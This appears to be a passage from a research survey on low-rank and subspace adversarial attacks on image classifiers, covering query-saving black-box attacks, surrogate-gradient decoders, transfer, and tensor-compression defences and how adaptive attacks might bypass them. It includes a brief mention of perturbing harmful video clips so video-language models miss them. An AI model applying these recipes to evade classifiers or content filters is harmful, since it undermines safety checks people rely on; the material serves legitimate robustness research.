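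Video-language models, which answer questions about a clip, usually read only some of its frames, and different models choose different ones. A perturbation concentrated on a few key frames may therefore never reach the model. FeatureFool avoids this problem by repeating its pattern in every frame, which corresponds to a constant time vector in TenAd's format. Tang and colleagues report that harmful clips altered this way escaped recognition by video-language models more than 70% of the time. They computed the pattern once, without searching over factors.

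Hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel instead of three colours, should suit factorisation even better. An image of 100 by 100 pixels with 200 wavelengths holds two million values, while a rank-1 perturbation of it takes 400 numbers. In an example from *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026), the attack shifts a cancer pixel's spectrum towards that of normal tissue, and the altered spectrum stays smooth across wavelengths. A few spectral patterns might be enough to describe such changes, but smoothness at each pixel doesn't make the whole perturbation low-rank, because the spectral change can differ from pixel to pixel. Computing the singular values of the perturbation, with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength, would show how many patterns it needs.

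## Fixed and learned subspaces compared with factorisation

A factorised attack that starts from random factors has no advantage until its queries have found useful row and column patterns. Most query-saving attacks avoid this delay by choosing a small set of directions before the first query, using what the attacker knows about images in general or about other models. However, these directions set a fixed limit on how much of the gradient the attack can recover.

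### Coarse grids and low frequencies

The simplest prior knowledge is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Suppose an attacker searches a 56 by 56 grid for each colour and enlarges it by copying each value into a block of 4 by 4 pixels. If c is the average correlation between the slopes of two pixels in a block, the captured share is on average about

$$\frac{1+15c}{16}.$$

If the slopes are unrelated, c is 0 and the share is 1/16, the same share that a random subspace of this size captures. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the share to 25%, which is what Li and colleagues reported for a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions.

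Low-frequency attacks use the same knowledge in another form. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses each colour channel as a weighted sum of cosine waves, and the attacker chooses weights only for the lowest-frequency waves. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) tested this with the white-box attack C&W. The restricted attack consistently found near-optimal perturbations until the subspace became so small that the success rate fell.

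Recent attacks still rely on low frequencies. The score-based attack in *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws its probes from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions out of 150,528. With an l2 budget of 4, its targeted version succeeded against a ResNet-50 on 36% of images within 5,000 queries and on 99% within 40,000, compared with 19% and 80% for Square Attack. A sixteenth of the dimensions is evidently enough even for targeted attacks at this budget. It's less clear how much of the advantage comes from the subspace, because GSBA^K also follows the decision boundary to shrink its perturbation and Square Attack doesn't.

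A 56 by 56 grid holds 3,136 numbers per channel, the same as two factors of rank 7 for a 224 by 224 channel. If the grid captures 25% of the gradient, it does so from the first query, whereas random rank-7 factors start at about 6%. But updating the factors changes which directions they can capture, and they can form checkerboards and sharp stripes that the grid can't represent. Which of the two eventually captures more depends on whether a smooth pattern or a low-rank one approximates the gradient better.

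Perturbations made by repeating a small tile across the image form a fixed subspace, and they have low rank but need not be smooth. Copying a 3-by-3-pixel tile in both directions gives a pattern of matrix rank at most 3 in each colour, however abruptly the tile's values change. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, used such tiles to build universal perturbations while querying each image only once or twice. With one query for each of 40,000 images, a tile defined by 27 numbers fooled a ResNet-50 on 67% of other images.

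### Autoencoders trained on images

An autoencoder can learn a search space from examples. In AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues trained one on unlabelled photographs, then searched its compressed layer and used the decoder to turn each candidate into a full-size perturbation. This approach relies on adversarial perturbations resembling images, in particular faint outlines of the target class.

They compared this with the same attack in the full space. The smaller search space reduced queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by at least 95% on ImageNet, where the full-space attack didn't succeed within its limit of 200,000 queries. The lower bound would be 93% if calculated from the mean of 13,525 queries in their main ImageNet results. All these attacks were targeted and used only 50 images from each dataset.

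The paper's better-known comparison is with the older attack ZOO, which used 2.2 million queries on ImageNet. The paper's attack used over 99% fewer queries, but both attacks searched the same reduced space, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the search space. The reduction must come mainly from replacing ZOO's value-by-value slope estimates with random directions.

On ImageNet, the learned decoder barely improved on bilinear resizing, which enlarges a small grid by interpolating between its values and needs no training. Tu and colleagues found that AutoZOOM took 14,229 queries with resizing, only 5% more than with the autoencoder. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where resizing took 624 queries and the autoencoder 259 in one setting. Assuming smooth perturbations seems to help less on 32 by 32 images. Yan and colleagues likewise found no improvement from searching at a lower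 resolution on CIFAR-10.

### Gradients from surrogate models

A surrogate's gradient is more specific prior knowledge, because it depends on the image under attack. Models trained for similar tasks tend to respond to similar features, so their gradients overlap far more than random directions do. One round of Subspace Attack, the method of Yan and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Choose one of several surrogates at random and switch off a random fraction of its units (dropout).
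2. Compute its gradient u at the current image.
3. Take the running estimate of the attacked model's gradient and make two versions, one with a little of u added and one with a little subtracted. Query the model once with each version.
4. Use the difference between the two losses to decide how much of u to put into the estimate, then take a PGD step.

Against an Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the attack needed a median of 96 queries and failed on 1.1% of images. Bandits, a score-based attack that also keeps a running gradient estimate but has no surrogate, needed a median of 222 and failed on 4.2%. The attack saves queries but needs training data, since Yan and colleagues trained their ImageNet surrogates on 75,000 labelled images.

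Dropout widens the search, because each set of dropped units gives a slightly different gradient. With surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, the attack without dropout failed on 9.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Dropout of up to one half cut this to 0.3% and reduced the mean number of queries from 519 to 392. When the surrogates were trained on the same data as the attacked model, dropout still lowered the failure rate, from 1.4% to 0.2%, but it raised the mean number of queries from 59 to 111. A narrow search can therefore save queries, but only if the attacker has good surrogates.

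*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) avoids the ceiling in another way, by using the surrogate's gradient only to guide random probes. A misleading surrogate then wastes queries but doesn't rule out any direction.

### The span of unlabelled images

Wang and colleagues use no surrogates. Their spanning attack computes a set of perpendicular directions that span 1,000 unlabelled photographs and draws all its probes from this span. The idea comes from their proof that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, the smallest adversarial perturbation is a weighted sum of training images. Whether anything similar holds for neural networks is an open problem.

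In experiments on a ResNet-50, the restriction cut the mean number of queries from 590 to 330 for a score-based attack and from 2,392 to 1,053 for Sign-OPT, and it also raised success rates. Photographs from another collection, Flickr8k, worked as well as ImageNet's. A span of 1,000 random noise images did slightly worse than no restriction, at 654 queries, so the benefit came from the content of the photographs and not the smaller dimension.

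Dropping the 200 directions in which the photographs vary most reduced the mean number of queries to 299, while dropping the 200 in which they vary least raised it to 354. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the patterns of natural images. The effect is modest, but it counts against choosing a subspace only by how well it reproduces images.

The gain formula, sd/m, gives a rough idea of how much each search space captures. The table assumes that query counts fall in proportion to the gain. The 25% in the first row is a reported value, and the rest are estimates from the savings above or from the dimension of the factors.

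| Search space | Share of the dimensions | Captured share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace of Li and colleagues, ImageNet | 6.25% | 25% | 4 |
| Image autoencoder, MNIST | 25% | about 40% | 1.6 |
| Image autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | 6.25% | about 10% | 1.6 |
| Image autoencoder, ImageNet | 1.15% | at least 17% | at least 15 |
| Span of 1,000 photographs, ImageNet | 0.66% | about 1.2% | 1.8 |
| Random rank-7 factors, 224 by 224 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 1 |

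The span of photographs captures less than twice what would be expected by chance, but using it nearly halves the number of queries. Capturing so little is enough because the l2 budget in these experiments was 12.3, many times the length of a typical shortest perturbation. Storing the 1,000 directions takes about 600 megabytes, whereas a grid or a pair of factors needs no stored directions.

### A decoder trained on surrogate gradients

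The 2026 attack by Liu, Shi and colleagues combines surrogate gradients with an autoencoder. They motivate it with the Jacobian argument for low rank, but the attack itself doesn't depend on that argument. It works like this:

1. Run 9,000 auxiliary images through a surrogate, DenseNet-121, and compute a gradient for each.
2. Compute an attribution map for each image, which estimates how much each region contributed to the surrogate's decision. Multiply the gradient by the map to suppress noisy slopes in unimportant regions.
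3. Train an autoencoder to reproduce both the original gradient g and the weighted gradient m. With hats for the reconstructions, the loss for each image is

$$(g-\hat g)^2+\alpha\,(m-\hat m)^2,$$

where α sets the importance of the weighted version.

4. During the attack, fill the compressed layer with random numbers and run the decoder. Its output is a full-size probe.
5. Hand these probes to an existing attack in place of its usual random ones.

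Step 5 makes the method easy to combine with other attacks. HSJA, for example, starts from an image on the decision boundary, adds random probes to it and checks which ones cause a misclassification. It estimates the direction away from the correct class by averaging the probes, after flipping the sign of those that leave the image correctly classified. It then takes a step in that direction and returns to the boundary by binary search. Combining the method with HSJA changes only the source of the probes.

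Liu, Shi and colleagues tested three decision-based attacks: HSJA, Sign-Opt and RamBoAttack. RamBoAttack changes the image block by block when gradient estimates become unreliable. The table shows the median l2 size of the perturbations without and with the decoder, with attribution maps computed by Grad-CAM.

| Attack | ImageNet, vision transformer | ImageNet, EfficientNet | CUB-200 birds, ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 |
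|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1.63 → 1.07 | 2.05 → 1.40 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 2.94 → 2.51 |
| Sign-Opt | 5.57 → 1.71 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 3.09 → 2.23 |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 2.73 → 1.79 |
| HSJA, targeted | 4.14 → 2.78 | 6.50 → 5.84 | 9.14 → 3.64 | 9.62 → 6.63 |

The decoder helps in every case, but by very different amounts. HSJA's perturbations shrink by 69% on the bird photographs and by only 15% on the cars. Other attribution methods give almost the same results as Grad-CAM.

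The headline saving in queries comes from the bird images, where plain HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the model's accuracy to 66% at an l2 budget of 2, and the version with the decoder needed fewer than 1,000. But plain HSJA also finished the full experiment at 66%. An attack's last few points of progress usually take the most queries, so a comparison at that level favours the faster attack.

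For score-based attacks, adding the decoder to Bandits reduced the median perturbation size from 11.18 to 2.73 on the bird images and from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet. But Bandits was a weak starting point. Even with the decoder, it did slightly worse on the bird images than plain HSJA, which uses only predicted labels.

Most of these tests use 100 images per model, although Liu, Shi and colleagues also ran the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against the vision transformer. Small samples are unlikely to explain differences as large as those on the bird images. A more serious problem is that the plain attacks had neither a surrogate model nor auxiliary images, so the table compares attackers with different resources.

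It also leaves out the closest competitors. QEBA, Li and colleagues' attack, follows the same steps as HSJA but draws its probes from a coarse grid or from low frequencies, so it needs no surrogate. NonLinear-BA, an earlier attack described in *Back in Black* (2021), used autoencoders and other generative networks to produce probes at the decision boundary. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell how much the attribution maps and the new autoencoder add beyond simply using smooth probes.

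One experiment suggests that much of the benefit of a learned decoder does not depend on training it on images similar to the target's. Liu, Shi and colleagues attacked a bird classifier that they had trained from scratch. Plain HSJA reached a median perturbation size of 1.81. A decoder trained on gradients for ImageNet photographs reduced this to 0.58, and one trained on gradients for celebrity faces reduced it to 0.75. Faces have little in common with birds, so the decoder probably learned patterns that most image classifiers respond to, perhaps including smoothness.

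### Why PCA failed where the autoencoder worked

If perturbations shared a small linear subspace, principal component analysis (PCA) should find it by applying an SVD to the collected gradients and keeping the leading directions. Liu, Shi and colleagues tried this with the same 9,000 images and surrogate, but the resulting attack did only about as well as the plain one. They take this as evidence that the gradients have a nonlinear structure, which only the autoencoder can capture.

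The test was unfavourable to PCA, though. It used 9,024 components, but 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions. If each gradient was one vector, PCA discarded nothing and had to add at least 24 arbitrary directions. Drawing probes evenly from all the components also gives the last one as much weight as the first, which ignores PCA's ordering. The subspace that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found useful in 2016 had only 100 dimensions. A fair test would try 100 or 1,000 components, or weight each component by its singular value.

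The decoder involves no matrix factorisation. Its outputs form a curved set, and "low-rank" here only means that the compressed layer is small. The curvature may help, because HSJA adds many probes together and the sums can leave the curved set. The size of the compressed layer therefore doesn't cap the dimension of the search the way the number of PCA components does.

### LSDAT and very small query budgets

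LSDAT also has "low-rank" in its full name, but it leaves the low-rank part of the image alone. Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2021), in *LSDAT*, split an image X into a low-rank background L and a sparse remainder S, which holds edges and fine details. They do this by solving

$$\min_{L,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\lVert S\rVert_1\quad\text{with } X=L+S,$$

where the first term is the nuclear norm of L, the second is the sum of the absolute values in S, and λ sets the balance between them. The attack splits a second image, from another class, in the same way. It then replaces the first image's sparse part with the second's in small steps, scales the change to fit the budget and queries the model after each step. If the label doesn't change, it tries another image, up to 100 in all.

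The attack uses the prior knowledge that edges matter more to a classifier than smooth backgrounds. For each second image, it searches along a single line, so it estimates no gradients and can succeed within a few queries. On a ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 20, it fooled the model on 76.8% of images, with an average of 21.5 queries per success. It needed only one query for 25.8% of images. HSJA fooled the model on 28.4% of images, with an average of 877 queries per success.

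Part of this speed comes from earlier attacks, because the faster version of LSDAT keeps a list of the second images that have worked before and tries those first. In one run, a single image accounted for 47% of the 384 successes, at about three queries each. Without the list, the success rate was nearly the same (75.2%), but the average number of queries rose to 35.6.

The perturbations are large, and more queries hardly improve them. Liu, Shi and colleagues ran the later version of this attack on EfficientNet with many queries, and its perturbations had a median l2 size of 16.33, compared with 1.30 to 1.49 for HSJA with their decoder. This agrees with the original results, where a budget of 10 was enough for just under half of the images. In the linear model, a perturbation 12 times as long as another successful one has a cosine of at most about 0.09 with the gradient, and moving further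 along the same line can't improve that angle.

The comparison mainly shows the difference between attacks that refine their direction and one that doesn't. It provides little evidence about low-rank search itself, because plain HSJA reached 2.05 on the same model. An attacker could run LSDAT for the first few dozen queries and then start HSJA from the result.

### Matching the search dimension to the query budget

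The squared cosine after q probes is sq/m, up to a ceiling of s, and this formula also helps in choosing the dimension m. A larger subspace raises the ceiling, but more probes are needed to reach it. Suppose, for example, that the captured share s is the square root of m/d, so that a sixteenth of the dimensions captures 25%. The table shows the squared cosine for grids of different sizes on a 224 by 224 colour image, with the best value in each row in bold.

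| Probes | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 | 112 × 112 | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **0.053** | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 0.063 | **0.106** | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.125 | **0.250** | 0.133 | 0.066 |
| 40,000 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.250 | **0.500** | 0.266 |

The best grid has about as many dimensions as the attacker has probes whenever doubling the number of dimensions less than doubles the captured share. The 14 by 14 grid can never succeed if the perturbation budget is less than four times the length of the shortest perturbation. Real attacks re-estimate the gradient after each step, so the numbers of dimensions and probes needn't match exactly, but probes from earlier steps remain useful as long as the gradient changes slowly.

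The tile sizes Willmott and colleagues chose follow this pattern. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the best tile had 27 values with one query per image and 192 with two, though the two attacks also used different optimisers. Targeted attacks needed 1,200 and 3,072 values, along with millions of queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small tiles restricted targeted attacks so much that the team searched the full image.

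An attacker who doesn't know in advance how many queries an image will take can start with a narrow search and widen it. Subspace Attack does this with dropout, which starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per round, reaching 50% after about 90 queries. PSBA, described in *BlackboxBench* (2023), builds on HSJA and QEBA and adjusts the scale of its subspace during the attack. By contrast, Reza and colleagues increase the number of probes per round, from 30 in the first round to 300 in the hundredth, but keep the same 9,408 frequencies throughout. The table suggests fewer frequencies might work better in the early rounds.

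Factors are easy to widen, because adding a column to U and a row to V keeps everything the attack has found. But the attack then has to find useful patterns for each new pair from a random start, unless it initialises the pair with a smooth pattern or a surrogate gradient's next singular vectors.

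## Transfer between models and success against defended models

An attacker can compute a whole perturbation on a surrogate model and submit it once to another model, hoping it works there too. Researchers call this transfer. Papers on low-rank attacks also use the word for a search space that an attacker builds on one model and uses against another, and for perturbations that fool more models because the attack reduced the surrogate's internal features to low rank. There is least evidence for the transfer of finished low-rank perturbations.

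### Finished low-rank perturbations

A direct test of how rank affects transfer would be to compute perturbations of several ranks on one classifier, scale them to the same size and count how often they fool other classifiers. Neither Savostianova and colleagues nor Liu, Shi and colleagues ran this test.

The LoRa-PGD experiments come closest to testing transfer with their transfer start, a single-step perturbation computed on an undefended model and truncated to rank r. On the robust ImageNet model Sa20, this start lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more than a random start does, while starting from Sa20's own gradient lowers it by 1.2 to 1.5 points more. The undefended model's perturbation may therefore help somewhat against the robust model. But the attack then takes ten gradient steps on Sa20 itself, and the random start sets one factor to zero, so part of the improvement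 may come from starting with two nonzero factors.

Other transfer results involve differently structured perturbations. FeatureFool's repeated pattern, which has rank 1 in time, transfers between models, but this doesn't show that the restriction helped. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) tries to improve transfer by confining perturbations of three-dimensional shapes to a low-rank subspace shared by many shapes, but that subspace belongs to a learned description of the shapes, not a pixel array. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, report good transfer for universal perturbations built from sparse singular vectors, but a sparse perturbation can have full matrix rank.

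### When a rank limit would help transfer

A rank limit leaves the perturbation less room to fit the peculiarities of one model, but it also makes the perturbation weaker. The linear model shows which effect is larger under an l2 budget. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and h the attacked model's. A perturbation along g raises the attacked model's loss in proportion to g·h/‖g‖. Now keep only the leading singular components of g and scale the result back up to the budget. If these components hold a share s of g's squared length and a share a of the inner product g·h, the effect on the attacked model changes by a factor of

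$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

On the surrogate, h equals g, so a equals s and the factor is √s, which is at most 1. On another model, truncation helps if a is larger than √s, which means the two models agree mainly on the leading components. The table gives the factor for a gradient with the spectrum that Cho, Ko and Kang measured on face photographs.

| Rank kept, out of 512 | Factor if agreement is spread like the squared length | Factor if all agreement is in the kept part |
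|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

At rank 50, truncation makes the transferred perturbation at most 9% weaker or 10% stronger in these two cases. Only very low ranks could strengthen it much, and they could also weaken it the most. Nobody has published the share of two models' agreement that lies in the leading singular components, which is needed to tell which column applies.

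The calculation covers a single gradient, and an attack with many steps can fit the surrogate more closely. Mi, Zhong and Li (2026) find in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* that iterative attacks tend to over-specialise to the surrogate's local gradients. A rank limit might reduce this over-specialisation. However, transfer experiments usually use an l-infinity budget, under which a rank limit weakens the attack much more.

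### Search spaces built on another model

A search space built from a surrogate model can be useful even if the surrogate only loosely resembles the attacked model, because the attacker still queries the attacked model to find the right direction within that space.

Liu, Shi and colleagues tested how closely the surrogate and its auxiliary images have to match the target. Their attack on the bird classifier trained from scratch worked even with a decoder trained on faces. The attack also covered two other image collections. The paired figures are for LIME and SHAP, two ways of computing the attribution maps.

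| Auxiliary images | Median l2 size | Accuracy left at an l2 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain HSJA) | 1.81 | 45% |
| ImageNet, many kinds of object | 0.58 / 0.62 | 10% / 10% |
| Caltech-101, many kinds of object | 0.64 / 0.63 | 13% / 12% |
| CelebA, faces | 0.75 / 0.77 | 19% / 19% |
| Stanford Cars | 0.79 / 0.80 | 20% / 21% |

Varied images work better than images of a single kind of object, but even images of cars or faces more than halve the perturbation size. In a separate test, Liu, Shi and colleagues raised the proportion of bird classes among the ImageNet images from 0% to 30%. The attack became stronger as the proportion rose, but it beat plain HSJA even at 0%.

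Using more auxiliary images did not consistently reduce the median size, which was 0.72 with 1,000 images, 0.79 with 3,000, 0.72 with 6,000 and 0.58 with 9,000. Since tripling the number from 1,000 made the result slightly worse, differences of a few hundredths are probably noise, including the gap between ImageNet and Caltech-101. The gap between ImageNet and cars is probably too large to be noise.

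To compare surrogates, they attacked a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with Caltech-101 as the auxiliary images. Plain HSJA reached a median perturbation size of 1.63. The decoder reduced this to 1.24–1.26 with a ResNet-50 as surrogate, 1.32–1.35 with DenseNet-121 and 1.43 with Inception-v3. All three surrogates are convolutional networks, so useful directions carry over to a very different architecture, though the savings are only 12% to 24%. With ImageNet photographs as the auxiliary images and DenseNet-121 as surrogate, the median was 1.07, a saving of 34%, so the choice of images mattered at least as much as the choice of surrogate.

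These results are good evidence that a learned search space transfers, but weaker evidence that the models share low-rank structure, since smoothness alone might explain the results.

### Low rank inside the surrogate

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature*, applied the SVD to a surrogate's internal features and put no rank limit on the perturbation. One round of their attack works as follows:

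1. Run the image through the surrogate up to a middle layer. The output has C channels, each a grid of H by W numbers. Arrange it as a matrix with C rows and HW columns.
2. Keep only the leading term of its SVD. Every channel now shows the same spatial pattern at a different strength.
3. Run the original features and the rank-1 version separately through the remaining layers, which gives two sets of class scores.
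4. Average the two sets, compute the loss and backpropagate it to the pixels.
5. Move each pixel value by a fixed step in the direction of its slope's sign.

The attack repeats this ten times with an l-infinity budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The leading pattern tends to cover the main object in the photograph, which most classifiers use. An ordinary attack can raise the loss through any of the surrogate's many other features, but these may matter less to other models, so those gains may not transfer. The rank-1 branch gives more weight to changes that disturb the shared pattern.

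Weng and colleagues added this step to several existing attacks, all variants of repeated FGSM, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Their published averages for undefended models include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds, so the averages below leave it out. The rows include the smallest and largest improvements for each group of models.

| Surrogate and base attack | Models attacked | Success without SVD | Success with SVD |
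|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, SI-NI-FGSM | 5 undefended | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Inception-v3, MI-FGSM | 5 undefended | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, VT-MI-FGSM | 5 undefended | 72.6% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-152, S²I-TI-DIM | 10 defences | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Inception-v3, TI-DIM | 10 defences | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, VT-TI-DIM | 10 defences | 58.8% | 68.0% |

The improvement is modest but consistent, and the extra branch adds only 22% to 31% to the running time. The attacker can still change every pixel freely, so success on the surrogate stays at about 99% or more, and the method avoids the loss of strength caused by limiting the perturbation's rank. It also beat NAA, an attack that estimates the importance of each neuron. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled the hardest of four adversarially trained models on 38.6% of images, compared with 31.5% for NAA.

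Transfer was best when the scores from the original and rank-1 features had equal weight, and much worse when the attack used only the rank-1 features. Keeping more than two singular components reduced the benefit, and from about five onwards the results levelled off as the truncated features approached the originals. A middle layer worked best. In the last convolutional layer, the leading component is close to the full feature map, so the rank-1 branch adds little.

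These tests don't rule out the simpler explanation that the improvement comes from combining two different versions of a network, whether or not one is low-rank. Averaging their scores resembles attacking two surrogates at once, which limits overfitting to either one. Dropout has a similar effect in Subspace Attack. Weng and colleagues varied the layer, the weights and the number of components, but they didn't test whether a second branch with randomly removed features would work as well.

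To support their explanation, they measured how similarly Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 responded to the attacked images. At the final layer, the similarity was 0.218 without the SVD and 0.245 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. For clean images, it was 0.441. With the SVD, the perturbations thus disturb the two networks in slightly more similar ways, but this could also happen with any attack that transfers better.

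A newer attack keeps more than the leading component. *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents LRS-Attack. The attack splits a layer's features into a low-rank part for patterns spread over the whole object and a sparse part for a few strong local details. It finds the two parts by repeatedly updating the sparse part, keeping only the largest entries, and then fitting two small factors to the rest. A warm start and the use of small factors make this faster than a full decomposition.

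Pu and colleagues present LRS-Attack, which uses the sparse part in shallow layers, both parts in middle layers and the low-rank part in deep layers, then combines the resulting class scores. Using three convolutional networks and three vision transformers as surrogates, they report that it consistently transferred better than earlier attacks to both kinds of architecture and to defended models. They attribute overfitting to redundant features and criticise earlier SVD attacks for relying on a single layer. In shallow layers, the sparse features keep local details that a rank-1 approximation would mostly remove, so their use counts against the idea that transferable information is simply low-rank.

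### Decoder attacks on defended models

Liu, Shi and colleagues also ran HSJA with their decoder against four defended models. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness. Defensive distillation trains a network on the class probabilities produced by an earlier network. The ranges in the table cover four attribution methods, and accuracy is measured at an l2 budget of 2 or an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

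| Defended model | Norm | Median size, plain → decoder | Accuracy left, plain → decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ResNet-50, birds | l2 | 2.95 → 0.88–0.92 | 74% → 24–26% |
| Distillation, ResNet-50, birds | l2 | 2.65 → 1.02–1.16 | 57% → 23–28% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18, ImageNet | l-infinity | 0.02 → 0.01 | 58% → 46–47% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet, ImageNet | l-infinity | 0.04 → 0.02–0.03 | 76% → 57–60% |

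The decoder helps much less on the two l-infinity models. Rounding makes their median sizes hard to compare, but accuracy falls by only 11 to 19 percentage points, compared with 29 to 50 on the l2 models. This difference may depend mainly on the dataset rather than the norm, because both l2 models classify birds and both l-infinity models classify ImageNet photographs. The decoder reduced the median size by 69% on the undefended bird model and by 70% on the TRADES model.

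The TRADES result also raises doubts about the defence. Adversarial training with an l2 budget of 5 raised the median perturbation size that HSJA with the decoder needs only from 0.82 to 0.88. A model that resisted perturbations of length 5 would not fail at 0.88, so either the training gave little protection or its budget used a different scale. Distillation is also a weak test, since Liu, Shi and colleagues note that earlier attacks broke it. The l-infinity models are more convincing cases, and a white-box attack on them would show how much room for improvement remains.

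### Defences that compress the input

Some defences instead use low rank to remove perturbations. They replace each incoming image with a low-rank approximation, in the hope that the perturbation disappears with the discarded components. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2020) proposed the first such defence based on tensor decomposition in *Applying Tensor Decomposition for the Robustness against Adversarial Attack*. They rebuilt images from CP or Tucker factors and passed the result through a small denoising network. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and less than 10% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under four standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose with the rank and then declined, because low ranks removed too much of the image and high ranks presumably kept too much of the perturbation.

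*TENSORSHIELD* (Entezari and Papalexakis, 2022) stacks five images into one array with modes for image, width, height and colour, and approximates the array with a tensor train of ranks 5, 90 and 3. Because there are only five images and three colours, only the middle rank compresses the array, limiting each colour channel to a matrix rank of 90. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images after attacks with an l-infinity budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. SLQ, an older defence, applies JPEG compression of random quality to small blocks.

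| Defence | PGD | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% | – |
| SLQ | 44.6% | 29.4% | 38.6% | 410 s |
| Tensor train, five images at once | 51.5% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 675 s |
| Tucker | 49.4% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 1,050 s |
| CP | 48.1% | 41.4% | 49.8% | 5,500 s |

The tensor train restores much of the accuracy without retraining the classifier. Entezari and Papalexakis don't list accuracy on clean ImageNet images after compression, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors come from the perturbation and how many from lost detail.

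In *Robust Adversarial Defense by Tensor Factorization* (2023), Bhattarai, Kaymak and colleagues cut each image into small, often overlapping patches, stacked them into an array and compressed it with a Tucker or tensor-train decomposition. They then reassembled the image, averaging the patches where they overlapped. They also factorised the classifier's weights. Their best results came close to those of the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

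| Dataset and budget | Patch defence, clean / attacked | Top RobustBench model, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 85.6% / 70.2% | 93.3% / 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 86.6% / 77.7% | 95.5% / 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 60.1% / 42.7% | 75.2% / 42.7% |

However, the two columns measure different things. Bhattarai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier without the compression step, which brought accuracy to almost zero, and only then compressed the attacked images. RobustBench evaluations attack the whole defended model. Bhattarai and colleagues also chose the patch size and ranks using images attacked in the same way as the test images. Accuracy under attack depended heavily on that choice, ranging from 61% to 72% among the five best settings for one CIFAR-10 model.

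Tests like this one measure transfer, since a classifier with compression in front of it is a different model from the classifier alone. TensorShield's results show a pattern typical of transfer. Single-step FGSM is weaker than PGD against the undefended classifier but stronger once the tensor train is added, as one would expect if PGD overfits the undefended classifier. Entezari and Papalexakis also chose the ranks at random to make attacks harder, and accuracy under PGD was then 50.5%. They report no attack that takes the compression into account.

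An attacker who knows about the compression could run it in every PGD round and either backpropagate through it or compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. If the defence chooses ranks at random, the attacker could average the gradients over several draws. Liu, Shi and colleagues point out that attacks adapted to a defence have broken many earlier defences. Until someone tests these compression defences against such an attack, their figures are little evidence of how well they would withstand informed attackers.

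### Which components hold the perturbation

Compression defences assume that the perturbation lies in the components they discard, while low-rank attacks concentrate it in a few leading components. Entezari and Papalexakis state that gradient-based attacks show up in an image's high-rank components, whereas Savostianova and colleagues concluded from changes in the same part of the spectrum that the perturbation has low rank. These views are compatible because the defence ranks the components of the attacked image, while the attack ranks those of the perturbation.

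A grey 224 by 224 channel with a value of 0.5 everywhere has one nonzero singular value, 112. A checkerboard of +0.05 and −0.05 added to it is a rank-1 perturbation with a singular value of 11.2. A defence that keeps one component of the attacked image removes the checkerboard completely, but a defence that keeps two preserves all of it. A perturbation of random +0.05 and −0.05 values has the same l2 norm, but its largest singular value is only about 1.5, and keeping two components preserves only about 3% of its squared length.

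A concentrated perturbation is therefore more likely to survive compression than a spread-out one of equal length. At rank 90, the checkerboard would survive in most photographs, because its singular value would exceed many of the image's. This makes a low-rank attack a natural way to get past a low-rank defence, though nobody seems to have tested LoRa-PGD against TensorShield.

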